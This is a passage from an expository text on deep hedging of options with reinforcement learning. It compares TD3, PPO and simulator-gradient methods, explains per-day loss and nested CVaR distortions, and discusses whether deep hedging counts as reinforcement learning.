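### Penalising each day's loss

Zernikov (2026), in *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?*, trained TD3 to hedge S&P 500 calls over 21 trading days, with a reward every day. The hedger owned the option and sold the index short, the reverse of the bank's positions. The option was revalued daily from observed option prices, so the reward required no pricing model. For each test year from 2015 to 2023, Zernikov trained the agent on earlier data.

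TD3 had the largest error in the tests by Ding and colleagues, but here it often beat a delta hedge updated every day, earning a higher total reward with less downside variation. It learned to sell fewer shares than the delta formula prescribes. When the index falls, volatility usually rises and supports the option's price, so the hedger needs less protection. The advantage was unreliable, since the agent lost reward on bad days in 2022 and its hedge raised the ordinary variance in 2023.

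The contrast with Ding and colleagues fits the idea that TD3 needs frequent rewards, but it is weak evidence because the two studies also used different data and objectives.

The difference in objectives is serious. Zernikov's reward for each day is a constant minus a multiple of that day's loss. Like the local shortfall penalty described earlier, it ignores later recoveries, so valuation errors no longer cancel out. With the faulty value of 13, a bank with the perfect hedge would record a loss of 3 at date 1 and a profit of 3 at date 2. The reward would penalize it for a loss of 3, although its true loss is zero.

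Nested CVaR causes a different distortion. Cherrat and colleagues consider a hedging error with N independent parts, one for each trading date, and a total standard deviation of σ. If the parts are normally distributed, the CVaR of the total at α = 0.05 is about −2.1σ, however often the bank trades. Nested CVaR adds the CVaRs of the parts, which gives −2.1σ√N, or about −7σ with monthly trading over a year and −33σ with daily trading.

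### Gradients through a simulator

Cherrat and colleagues note that in deep hedging, the learning signal for each trade comes only from the final profit or loss. Their version still came within 2% of reference solutions from dynamic programming.

It can do this because the final result is a known formula in the holdings. In the example, if the bank holds a₀ shares from date 0 and a₁ from date 1, its profit is

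5 + a₀ × (first price change) + a₁ × (second price change) − payout

The derivative with respect to each holding is the price change that follows it. Automatic differentiation, which is also used to train neural networks, can calculate such derivatives through the whole simulated episode. This table shows how fast the squared error changes as each holding increases. The bank again starts with 0.2 shares, then holds one share if the price is 110 and none if it is 90.

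| Price path | Final profit | Derivative for the first holding | Derivative for the second holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 110, 120 | −3 | −60 | −60 |
| 100, 110, 100 | −3 | −60 | +60 |
| 100, 90, 100 | +3 | −60 | +60 |
| 100, 90, 80 | +3 | −60 | −60 |

On every path, a larger first holding would reduce the error, so the derivatives for that holding all have the same sign. For the second holding, the derivatives cancel at both 110 and 90 because those holdings were already right. One number at the end of each episode is therefore enough to identify the wrong decision, and the first date receives a learning signal in the first update.

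An ordinary policy gradient has to estimate the same slope by trial and error. If it adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to both holdings on the first price path, its single-episode estimate of the slope, which is −60, has a standard deviation of about 115, even after it subtracts the average squared error as a baseline. This may explain much of PPO's disadvantage in the experiment by Neagu and colleagues.

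Whether a late reward does harm depends on how the agent learns from it. Timing makes no difference to deep hedging, which adds up the rewards before it differentiates. The total is the same in all three columns of the earlier table, so deep hedging makes identical updates under each. TD3 builds its value estimates one reward at a time, so timing can affect its updates.

In *Is Deep Hedging Reinforcement Learning?*, Godin (2026) responds to colleagues who think that a method with feedback only on the last date is not reinforcement learning. Godin points out that Monte Carlo methods have always learned from complete episodes, and describes deep hedging as a Monte Carlo method that carries the whole episode's result back to every decision in a single update. That description is fair, but it omits part of deep hedging's advantage. A Monte Carlo return gives every decision on a path the same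 final score, whereas the derivative that deep hedging computes for each decision also includes the price change that followed it.

Exploration is also easier. The method assumes either that the bank's trades do not affect the share price or that the simulator includes their effect. If the trades do not affect the price, a single price path shows what any holding would have earned, so Godin argues that the agent does not need to try alternatives.

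Bad outcomes are still scarce because, as Godin explains, the CVaR update combines the derivatives from only the worst paths in each batch. A bank can compensate by simulating more paths, which takes little compute.

The robot in the crater problem could not learn this way because it chooses between two routes, with none in between. A small change in its policy changes the probability of each route but not the return of a trip it has already made, so the derivative along that trip is zero. The robot has to use Q-learning or an ordinary policy gradient instead.
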